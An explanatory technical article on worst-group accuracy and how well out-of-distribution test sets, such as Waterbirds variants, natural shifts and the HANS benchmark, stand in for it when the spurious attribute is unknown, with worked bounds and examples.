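# Measuring robustness when the worst group is unknown: out-of-distribution test sets as proxies for worst-group accuracy

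## Worst-group accuracy and what it needs to know

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or whether an online comment is toxic. Researchers usually measure its quality by average accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. For a stricter measure, worst-group accuracy, they sort the test examples into groups, compute the accuracy within each group, and take the lowest. They do this because a classifier can reach a high average by relying on a feature that usually appears with the correct label but doesn't determine it, and then mislabel the examples where the two don't appear together.

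Test examples can be sorted into groups only if someone has already identified the misleading feature and recorded its value for every example. When no one has, a common response is to test the classifier on data that differ from its training data and treat the score as a sign of how it would perform on the unidentified groups. How reliable that sign is matters in practice because real data rarely come with a list of the features that might mislead a model.

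### Groups and the formula

A classifier $f$ assigns a label $f(x)$ to an input $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The usual way to train $f$ is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which seeks to minimize average error on the training examples. Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

A spurious attribute, written $a$, is a feature of the input that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Negation words are a well-studied case. In one language task the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The paid workers who wrote the training sentences often used words like "never" or "nothing" when they needed a contradiction, and a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever such a word turns up.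 A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, $g = (y, a)$. Here three labels and two attribute values (negation word present or absent) make six groups. If $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$ and $|D_g|$ is their number, then

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) \;=\; \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$ equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The expression after the minimum is therefore the accuracy within one group, and the minimum runs over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of all groups.

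Worst-group accuracy owes its present role to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which models the training distribution as a mixture of groups, weighted by how common each is. A group shift is a change in these weights between training and use. If the new weights are $q_g$ and the accuracy within each group is $\mathrm{Acc}_g$, accuracy after the shift is $\sum_g q_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$. This weighted average cannot fall below the lowest group accuracy, and it equals that accuracy when all the weight is on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the accuracy under the most damaging possible group shift.

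Sagawa and colleagues made this argument for loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) and built a training method on it. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the largest group loss, whereas ERM minimizes the average loss. Others had already used this idea for changes in label frequencies and data sources. Their contribution was to apply it to large neural networks, with groups built from spurious attributes.

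### Waterbirds

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset Sagawa and colleagues made for the purpose. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still lists it among the field's widely used benchmarks. Sagawa's team cut birds out of a collection of photographs that came with pixel-accurate outlines, then pasted them onto backgrounds from a second collection. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The team labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The background is the spurious attribute, and in the training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

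In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on these pictures with ERM. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 72.6% on waterbirds shown on land. The table shows its accuracy for each group alongside the group sizes listed in *ExMap* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99.3% |
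| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 96.3% |

The test set splits each bird type equally between the two backgrounds, so a plain average over its images would be only about 85.9%. The published 97.3% follows a convention from Sagawa and colleagues, which weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set. This gives the accuracy expected if the test images had the same mix of groups as the training images, but it also hides the failure. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so the average would still have been about 96.5% if the model had got every one of them wrong. A classifier that used only the background would average 95.0%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

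Sagawa and colleagues observed something similar in their experiments. Their ERM model, trained with standard settings, also averaged 97.3% accuracy, with 60.0% on its worst group. When they added a strong penalty on large parameter values, average accuracy fell to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst group was at 6.7%. Across the three runs, average accuracy varied by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 50.

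Worst-group accuracy also requires enough test examples in the smallest group, which is why the Waterbirds test set is balanced. With 642 pictures of waterbirds on land, the standard error of the 72.6% accuracy is a little under two percentage points. A test set of the same size with the training proportions would have about 68 such pictures, and the standard error would exceed five points. More of the rare pictures could be added to Waterbirds at will, but this is seldom possible with data from real use. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, includes a dataset of online comments. It kept eight demographic identities with at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments each, and left out one more because there were too few comments.

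Worst-group accuracy is also not a lower bound on accuracy if the examples within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by altering what the minority groups of Waterbirds contain while keeping the group labels the same. PDE, an existing method that had the slightly better worst-group accuracy on the original images, lost about 34.7% after the change.

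### Three states of knowledge

What a researcher can do about a weak group depends on where the attribute labels are, if there are any.

The easiest case is when the training data include group labels. In Waterbirds, every training picture of a bird is labelled with its background, so group DRO can work directly on the group with the largest loss. In the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, it brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.4%, with an average accuracy of 93.5%. But someone has to add these labels, which for a set of comments means reading each one and marking every demographic identity it mentions.

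Some methods need attribute labels only on a small validation set, the held-out examples on which researchers compare settings before they use the test set. These include many methods that sound as if they need no group labels. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) is subtitled "Improving Group Robustness without Training Group Information", and it uses group labels in validation but not in training. The method first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples that it gets wrong. It then trains a second model in which those examples count many times over. This works because early mistakes fall heavily on the rare groups: waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and 19.1% of the mistakes. But JTT has several settings, such as how long the first model trains, and Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. JTT reached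 86.7% on the worst group with settings chosen this way, compared with 62.5% when they were chosen by average validation accuracy. The 72.6% for ordinary training also came from a model tuned with group labels.

The authors say all this openly, and later papers routinely make the same distinction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduces deep feature reweighting (DFR), notes that competing methods trained without group labels are still tuned on group-labelled validation data. DFR itself uses such data to retrain the last layer. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, sort methods along the same lines. They put group DRO in one class, JTT and DFR in another, and in a third a few methods that use no group labels in training or validation.

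Sometimes nobody has named the relevant attribute. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens, which differed between hospitals. Hospital tags, stripes and medical devices in such scans may all correlate with the diagnosis, but the datasets don't label them. Other cues may be patterns too fine for people to see. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) observes that disadvantaged groups are also hard to define in advance because several traits can intersect.

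We cannot evaluate the formula in this setting, because building the sets $D_g$ requires the value of $a$ for each test example. We can still use the labels $y$ to compute accuracy for each class, but that may show little. On a test set with the training proportions, the accuracy of the ERM model in the table would be about 98.0% on landbirds and 95.1% on waterbirds, which gives no sign of its worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Taking the minimum over every conceivable attribute doesn't help either. If the attribute is the classifier's own prediction, the waterbirds it classifies as landbirds form a group with zero accuracy, and any classifier that makes even one mistake has such a group. The minimum is therefore informative only after someone has specified which groups count.

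Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test set, even when the method being scored uses none. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, mainly in the setting where attributes are unknown in both training and validation, which it calls the hardest but most realistic. In that setting, JTT scored 71.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 69.1% for ERM. The researchers could compute these scores because the Waterbirds test images have background labels, which they withheld from the algorithms. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023), which trains and tunes its models without group labels, acknowledges that the benchmarks differ in this way from real cases with unknown attributes. A hospital that hasn't identified a cue in its scans can run the same algorithms, but it cannot compute their worst-group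 accuracy.

### Proxy test sets

The hospital can instead test its model on other data. A proxy test set is an out-of-distribution test set whose score is used in place of a worst-group accuracy that nobody can compute. The score is usually accuracy over the whole set, without dividing it into groups. Ye and colleagues note that this is accepted practice when a test set exists specifically to measure robustness to spurious correlations.

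Constructed proxy test sets contain examples that someone wrote, edited or filtered so that a suspected shortcut, or an existing model, fails on them. *ExMap* includes a simple one, a version of the Waterbirds test images with the backgrounds removed, so that a classifier can't rely on the background. HANS, a set of sentence pairs, is a similar test for language. To build such a set, someone has to suspect a particular shortcut, or at least have a model whose mistakes can guide the choice of examples. Natural test sets require neither, because they consist of real data from another time, place or source, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training scans. The tokens and tags will probably be different there, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

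A score on either kind of set needs a baseline for comparison, usually in-distribution accuracy. Accuracy on the line is a pattern across many models in which out-of-distribution accuracy rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy, after a standard rescaling of both.

Researchers who use out-of-distribution test sets this way hope that models relying on a shortcut will lose accuracy wherever the shortcut fails. If the new hospital uses different tokens, a network that relies on the tokens should lose more accuracy there than one that relies on the lungs. A researcher could then choose the second network without knowing that the tokens exist. The more ambitious hope is that this also works for shortcuts that the test set does not disturb. On this view, a model that stays accurate when one misleading cue fails has learned more of what determines the label, so it should also stay accurate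 in groups defined by other cues that nobody has identified.

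## What a shifted test set can prove about an unknown group

Arithmetic partly determines what a proxy score can show about the worst group. In the simplest case, the proxy test set differs from the data the model will be used on only in the proportions of the groups, and the model's accuracy within each group is the same on both. A researcher sees only the overall accuracy, but it still limits how high or low the worst group's accuracy can be.

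### A ceiling and a floor

If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the proxy set, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{proxy}} \;=\; \sum_{g} q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g \;\ge\; \mathrm{WGA}.$$

The proxy accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-group accuracy. A model that scores 70% on the proxy set has at least one group at 70% or below, whatever each group's share of the set. The bound may be far above the actual worst-group accuracy, though. For the ERM model in the Waterbirds table, it is about 13 points too high.

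A floor comes from counting mistakes. Write $e$ for an error rate (one minus accuracy) and $w$ for the worst group. The mistakes in group $w$ are only some of the mistakes in the whole set, so $q_w e_w \le e_{\text{proxy}}$, and therefore

$$e_w \;\le\; \frac{e_{\text{proxy}}}{q_w}.$$

The two sides are equal when every mistake falls in the worst group. The next table applies the bound to a model with 10% error on the proxy set. Its last column gives the proxy error needed to guarantee 80% worst-group accuracy.

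| Worst group's share of the proxy set | Guaranteed worst-group accuracy at 10% proxy error | Proxy error needed to guarantee 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 25% | 60% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | no guarantee | 1% |

The lower bound on worst-group accuracy is informative only if the worst group's share of the test set exceeds the model's error on that set. On Waterbirds, the ERM model mislabels 14.1% of the test images, but waterbirds on land make up only 11.1% of them, so the formula allows an error above 100% and guarantees nothing. Separating the images by label, which doesn't require knowing the background, gives a much better bound. The model mislabels about 15.6% of the waterbirds, and half of the waterbird images show land, so its error on waterbirds on land is at most 31.1%. The same calculation for landbirds gives at most 27.4%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore at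 least 68.9%, which is 3.7 percentage points below the true 72.6%.

But this calculation relies on half of the pictures in each class showing each background, which we know only because Sagawa's team arranged it. In general, $q_w$ is unknown whenever the attribute is. To find it, someone would have to identify the attribute and count the examples that have it, and anyone who had labelled every test example could compute worst-group accuracy directly. A hospital might know from its records what fraction of its patients had a certain device without knowing which scans show it, but there are no such records for a cue that nobody has thought of. The worst group can also differ between models, so one value of $q_w$ may not work for all of them. Some methods instead assume a minimum size for the groups they consider, and these need no shifted data.

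### A higher score with a worse group

Researchers mostly use proxy sets to compare models, but the model with the higher proxy accuracy can have the lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose a proxy set has two common groups with 45% of the examples each and two rare ones with 5% each. Model A gets 90% right in both common groups and 60% in both rare ones. Model B gets 94% and 40%. Model A's proxy accuracy is 87.0% and model B's is 88.6%, so B looks more robust, but its worst-group accuracy is 20 points lower.

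The common groups outnumber the rare ones by nine to one, so each point gained on them makes up for a loss of up to nine points on the rare ones. How the two models compare depends on the mix:

| Combined share of the two rare groups | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 67.0% |

If the training data had the mix in the top row, the proxy set in the middle row would have twice as many rare cases. Both models would lose accuracy on it, as expected from a harder test, but their ranking would still be wrong. The ranking becomes correct only when the rare groups make up more than a sixth of the set.

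How large a gain would prove that B's worst group is better than A's? The floor for B has to lie above the ceiling for A, which requires

$$e_{\text{proxy}}(B) \;<\; q_w\, e_{\text{proxy}}(A),$$

where $q_w$ is the share of B's worst group. If that share is 50%, B must make fewer than half as many mistakes as A. If it is 5%, B must eliminate more than 95% of them. Against model A's proxy error of 13.0%, this means an accuracy above 99.35%. Published gains on shifted test sets are seldom anything like this, so an argument from such a gain to a better worst group has to rest on something besides the score.

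### When the same groups are not there

Even these bounds assume that the proxy set contains the right groups, with the right kind of examples in them and correct labels.

If the proxy set leaves out the worst group, that group's share is zero and the proxy score gives no lower bound on worst-group accuracy. For example, sentence pairs without negation words cannot show how a model handles negation. The upper bound still holds, because leaving out groups can't raise the minimum over all of them. It fails when the proxy set includes groups that never occur in use, since a low score may then come entirely from those groups.

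The inputs within a group can also change. Suppose a model gets 90% right in every group, but blurred images from a new hospital's scanner lower its accuracy by ten points in each. Proxy accuracy is then 80%, so the ceiling would put worst-group accuracy at 80% or less, even though worst-group accuracy is 90% on the images the hospital wants to use the model for. Unusually clear images would cause the opposite mistake. Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue slides, involves this kind of change. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes its training slides as coming from three hospitals and its test slides from a fourth, with hospitals differing in how they stain and collect samples.

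If a fraction $r$ of the proxy labels is wrong, the measured error can differ from the true error by up to $r$ in either direction, and the floor becomes $e_w \le (e_{\text{proxy}} + r)/q_w$. When $q_w$ is 5%, having 2% of the labels wrong adds 40 points to the largest possible worst-group error but moves the ceiling by only two points.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

The scanner example and the Waterbirds example differ in what changes between training and testing. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) formally defined this difference in *OoD-Bench*. In their model, some features of an input determine its label, and the remaining features, written $z$, do not. For an image of an airplane, $z$ includes the plane's color and whether it has landed. They assume that each label is as frequent in testing as in training and that the rule connecting the determining features to the label stays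 the same. Any change between training and testing must then involve $z$.

Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two, and these form the set $\mathcal{S}$. The values that occur in both form the set $\mathcal{T}$. The two kinds of shift are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

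Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures how much of the data has features that appear in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the link between shared features and the label changes from one dataset to the other. The square root in $D_{\text{cor}}$ gives little weight to features that rarely appear in one of the datasets. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, describing diversity shift as test data from a region of inputs not seen in training and correlation shift as a change or reversal of spurious correlations.

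For example, a training set might have two equally common kinds of bird and two equally common backgrounds, with the background matching the bird in 95% of the pictures. If it matches in only 50% of the test pictures, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.45. If it matches in 5%, the link has reversed and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.90. $D_{\text{div}}$ is zero in both cases because every test background also appears in training. If a fifth of the test pictures showed a desert, which no training picture does, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 0.1.

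Correlation shift tests reliance on a shortcut directly because it can change how often each group occurs while leaving the examples within the groups alone. Let $p_g$ be the training shares, and let $V$ be half the sum of the absolute differences $|p_g - q_g|$, which is the fraction of examples that has moved from one group to another. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ID}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{proxy}} \;=\; \sum_g (p_g-q_g)\,\mathrm{Acc}_g \;\le\; V\,\big(\max_g \mathrm{Acc}_g - \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g\big).$$

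Since $V$ is never more than 1, the gap between the best and the worst group is at least as large as the drop in accuracy. In Waterbirds, accuracy falls by 11.4 points between the training mix and the test mix, and $V$ is 0.45, so the gap must be at least 11.4/0.45, or about 25 points. The actual gap is 26.7. If the label frequencies have not changed, a drop also means that accuracy varies with the attribute among examples that share a label. If a model were as accurate on waterbirds over land as over water, and likewise for landbirds, its accuracy would not drop.

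A small drop does not prove that the gap is small, because if $V$ is zero, the drop is zero however large the gap is. For example, images of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. At a second hospital that treats its patients the same way, tubes will accompany collapsed lungs just as often. The network may do well there and still miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated.

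Diversity shift gives weaker evidence in both directions, because new kinds of input can hurt a model that uses the right features and can leave a shortcut working. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* that a change of telephone line or audio compression makes almost any detector of synthetic speech worse, but that this doesn't show the detector learned the wrong features. A detector that relies on a shortcut fails more selectively. In their main training corpus, the silence around the speech differs between real and fake recordings, so they padded test recordings with four seconds of silence or noise and left the speech unchanged.

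Two of Rubio and colleagues' detectors had error scores of 0.004 and 0.109 on unaltered recordings, where lower is better. When the researchers padded the fake recordings with silence, the scores rose to between about 0.18 and 0.27 for the better detector and between about 0.15 and 0.26 for the other, erasing an advantage of more than twentyfold. Testing on recordings from a new source could not have shown that the silence was responsible for that loss, because much else would have changed too.

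Natural test sets usually combine both kinds of shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* classes FMoW, a satellite-image benchmark, as a case where the group mix and the inputs both change. If $\mathrm{Acc}'_g$ is the accuracy within a group on the new inputs, the drop has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ID}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{proxy}} \;=\; \sum_g (p_g-q_g)\,\mathrm{Acc}_g \;+\; \sum_g q_g\,(\mathrm{Acc}_g-\mathrm{Acc}'_g).$$

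The first sum on the right-hand side of the equation reflects the change in mix, and the second reflects the change in inputs. Without group labels, a researcher can see only their total. An eight-point drop in accuracy could come entirely from a shortcut or entirely from a poor camera. It could also combine a twelve-point drop from a shortcut with a four-point gain from easier images.

### When relying on the shortcut stops paying

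A correlation shift can thus reveal a gap between groups, but it may still favor the model with the larger gap, as models A and B showed. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) ask when a shift is strong enough to avoid this. They study domain generalization, which aims to train models that work on data from sources absent in training. Methods for this often try to discard spurious features, whose link with the label is unstable, and keep the stable ones. Yet ERM has the highest out-of-distribution accuracy on many popular benchmarks, although one would expect these methods to beat it on shifted data.

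Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues blame benchmarks for the impression that spurious features do little harm in practice. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but doesn't shift those correlations in a way that hurts models relying on them. Stanford HAI partly funded the work, and its account, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), describes such benchmarks as ones on which a model can use every correlation in its training data and still generalize well.

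*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same line of work, states that a test is reliable only if the correlations between the label and features that do not cause it either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio out of distribution.

A small calculation shows why a mere weakening is not enough. It simplifies a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which predicts a number rather than a label. The outcome is $Y = 2U + Z$, where $U$ and $Z$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A stable feature shows $U$ exactly. A spurious feature $X = sZ + \xi$ gives an indirect and noisy view of $Z$, and both its strength $s$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of its noise $\xi$ can change. A model that predicts $2U + wX$ has the mean squared error

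$$E(w) \;=\; (1-ws)^2 + w^2\tau^2.$$

A model that ignores the spurious feature has $w=0$ and an error of 1 everywhere. Using the feature (with $w>0$) is harmful when $E(w) > 1$, that is, when $w(s^2+\tau^2) > 2s$. This holds for every such $w$ if the link has reversed, and it also holds if the link keeps its direction but the noise becomes large enough. With $s=1$ and $\tau^2=0.25$ in training, ERM settles on $w=0.8$. Its error then depends on the test data as follows:

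| Test data | $s$ | $\tau^2$ | Error of ERM | Error without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Link half as strong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Link absent | 0 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Link intact, much more noise | 1 | 2 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Link reversed | −1 | 0.25 | 3.40 | 1.00 |

When the link is half as strong, ERM's error more than doubles, but ERM still does better than the model that avoids the spurious feature. A researcher who used this test set to choose between them would choose ERM, which relies on that feature. When the link is reversed, ERM's error is 17 times its training error. In the original simulation, which has noise in every variable, the factor is about 18, and a larger training sample does not reduce it.

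### Why the line disappears

Conditions on spurious features are hard to check in real data, where nobody knows the features. Accuracy on the line gives Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues something they can observe. Their main result is that a shift which meets their conditions does not produce a strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write the pattern as

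$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } f.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, is the standard rescaling, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When $\epsilon$ is small, all models $f$ lie close to one line, and the sign of $a$ determines whether the line rises or falls.

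The calculation above shows the mechanism, using squared error instead of accuracy. As models' reliance on the spurious feature increases from $w=0$ to $w=0.8$, in-distribution error falls steadily. When the feature's link to the label is half as strong, out-of-distribution error falls too, so the two errors are positively related. When the link reverses, out-of-distribution error rises and the relation is negative. Under heavy noise, out-of-distribution error falls until $w$ reaches a third and then rises, so the relation isn't linear.

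Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most of them show accuracy on the line. By their criterion, most leading benchmarks are therefore misspecified. If the conditions guarantee that the line disappears, a benchmark with a line cannot meet them. To conclude that it also fails to reveal reliance on spurious features, the conditions must be necessary as well as sufficient, because otherwise a benchmark might reveal that reliance without meeting them. The abstract of a March 2025 talk, MIT LIDS's *Autonomy Tea Talk* (2025), called the conditions sufficient and "in some cases necessary", whereas the later version presented at ICLR makes the stronger claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

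The paper claims that benchmarks with accuracy on the line lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations. Salaudeen overstates this in the Stanford article by saying that these benchmarks contain no spurious correlations that models should ignore. The chest tubes at the second hospital create a dangerous spurious correlation, but testing on that hospital's scans would not expose a model that relies on it.

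The paper catalogs the few datasets that pass the audit and looks for what they have in common. Among other things, it suggests searching for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disturb familiar correlations. A pandemic might change which patients a hospital scans and with what equipment, without changing how a collapsed lung appears on a scan.

Reversals are easiest to obtain by design, as in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits colored red or green. Color is correlated with the label in the training images, and the correlation is reversed in the test images. Experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) show that the difficulty of this test also depends on the training data. Standard methods did badly on the reversed images when all of their training data had the usual correlation,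 and adding more data of the same kind left a large gap. When the added data had the reversed correlation, accuracy became much more similar across the color settings. The same test set can therefore expose a shortcut in one model but not in another trained on different data.

### What the conditions leave out

The theory divides features into stable and spurious ones, but real test sets can depart from it in several ways. *OoD-Bench* explicitly assumes a fixed labelling rule. If radiologists at a new hospital apply a stricter standard for pneumonia, a model can lose accuracy there without using any shortcut, and the worst group defined by the old labels no longer exactly matches the one defined by the new labels.

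*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that label noise combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to break accuracy on the line and even make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. So the absence of a line doesn't show that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, even though the presence of one counts against it.

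The choice of models also matters, because the formula for the line covers all models and an audit can test only some of them. In the table's reversed-link case, the audited models might all rely equally on the spurious feature ($w=0.8$) but differ in how accurately they measure the stable one. If imprecision in that measurement adds $v$ to the error, a model's error is $0.20+v$ in distribution and $3.40+v$ out of distribution. Models with a smaller $v$ do better on both, so the models form a rising line even though relying on the shortcut greatly increases error under the shift. Many networks trained by ERM on the same data could resemble this collection. An audit is much more convincing if some of its models avoid the shortcut.

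A positive linear relation across a whole test set also may not hold within its parts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later found large subsets of standard test sets where the relation is negative. Similarly, model B is ahead of model A on the full proxy set but far behind on the rare groups within it.

When the worst group is unknown, the most serious gap is that a shift may meet the conditions for one spurious feature but not another. A network that relies on chest tubes can lose accuracy on scans of patients who have not yet been treated. But if those scans carry the same metal tokens as the training scans, in the same relation to the diagnosis, relying on the tokens will not reduce a network's accuracy.

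## Test sets built to defeat suspected shortcuts

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can write test examples on which it must fail, instead of relying on natural data to expose it. Several well-known test sets of this kind are for natural language inference (NLI), the task in the earlier example about negation words. Each NLI example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, and otherwise "contradiction" or "neutral". MultiNLI (MNLI), a standard training set for the task, has 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres of text.

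### HANS and word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI often compare the two sentences' words rather than their meanings. They described three such heuristics and built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which each heuristic is wrong half the time.

| Heuristic | A premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Pair on which this is wrong | MNLI pairs for / against |
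|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." | 1,004 / 58 |

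Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts in the upper rows include those in the lower rows. The spurious attribute here is full word overlap, and the group at risk is the pairs with full overlap but no entailment. This group contains only 261 training pairs, less than 0.07% of MNLI, and even these may not discourage the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle them with a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

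For each heuristic, McCoy and his coauthors wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make every sentence plausible, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "not entailed".

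Every pair in HANS has full word overlap. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", while the first sentence in the table's pair about the doctors does not entail the second. A model that relies on overlap predicts entailment for both pairs, so it scores 100% on one half of HANS and zero on the other. BERT, then one of the best language models, came close to this pattern after training on MNLI. Its accuracy was 84% on the MNLI test set, but on HANS it averaged about 98% over the templates with entailment and 12% over those without. It was wrong on every pair that simply swapped subject and object.

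Difficulty alone doesn't explain these results. Paid online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), and three linguists averaged 97%.

A model can also easily score high on HANS for the wrong reason. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. They then withheld some templates from the added data to test whether BERT would generalize to them. Sometimes it did, scoring 100% on subject-object swaps that it had not trained on. But its accuracy on passive sentences with entailment fell from 100% after training on MNLI alone to zero when they withheld those sentences from the added data. The added data still contained many passive sentences without entailment, so BERT had probably learned to label any pair with a passive premise "not entailed".

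Newer models still make these mistakes after training on MNLI. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports 52.4% on HANS for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa, a later model of similar design with more pretraining. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailment half of HANS. Their scores rose to 47.5% and 50.3% when training also included plain-language guidance about the task. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) also uses HANS to measure a blind spot in Llama-2-7B after training on MNLI. All these models learned from MNLI, the dataset that teaches the heuristics. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about the largest models of 2026, which people mostly use through instructions, without separate training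 on MNLI.

### What the two halves reveal

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer tried to stop BERT from using word overlap. They first trained a simple classifier on only five measures of overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They then trained BERT on MNLI and weighted each pair by one minus the probability that the simple classifier assigned to the correct label, so pairs solvable by overlap alone received little weight. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.5%.

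They also tried training BERT together with the simple classifier. In bias product, training multiplies the two models' probabilities, so BERT gains little from learning what the classifier already supplies. Only BERT is used at test time. In learned-mixin +H, BERT also learns how much weight to give the classifier on each pair, and a penalty keeps that weight from shrinking to zero. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the strength of this penalty on the test set. The table gives the average score for each half over the three heuristics, and its last column gives the lowest score among the six combinations of heuristic and correct answer.

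| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS | Entailed half | Not-entailed half | Lowest of six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% | 7.9% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Bias product | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 53.7% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% | 13.3% |

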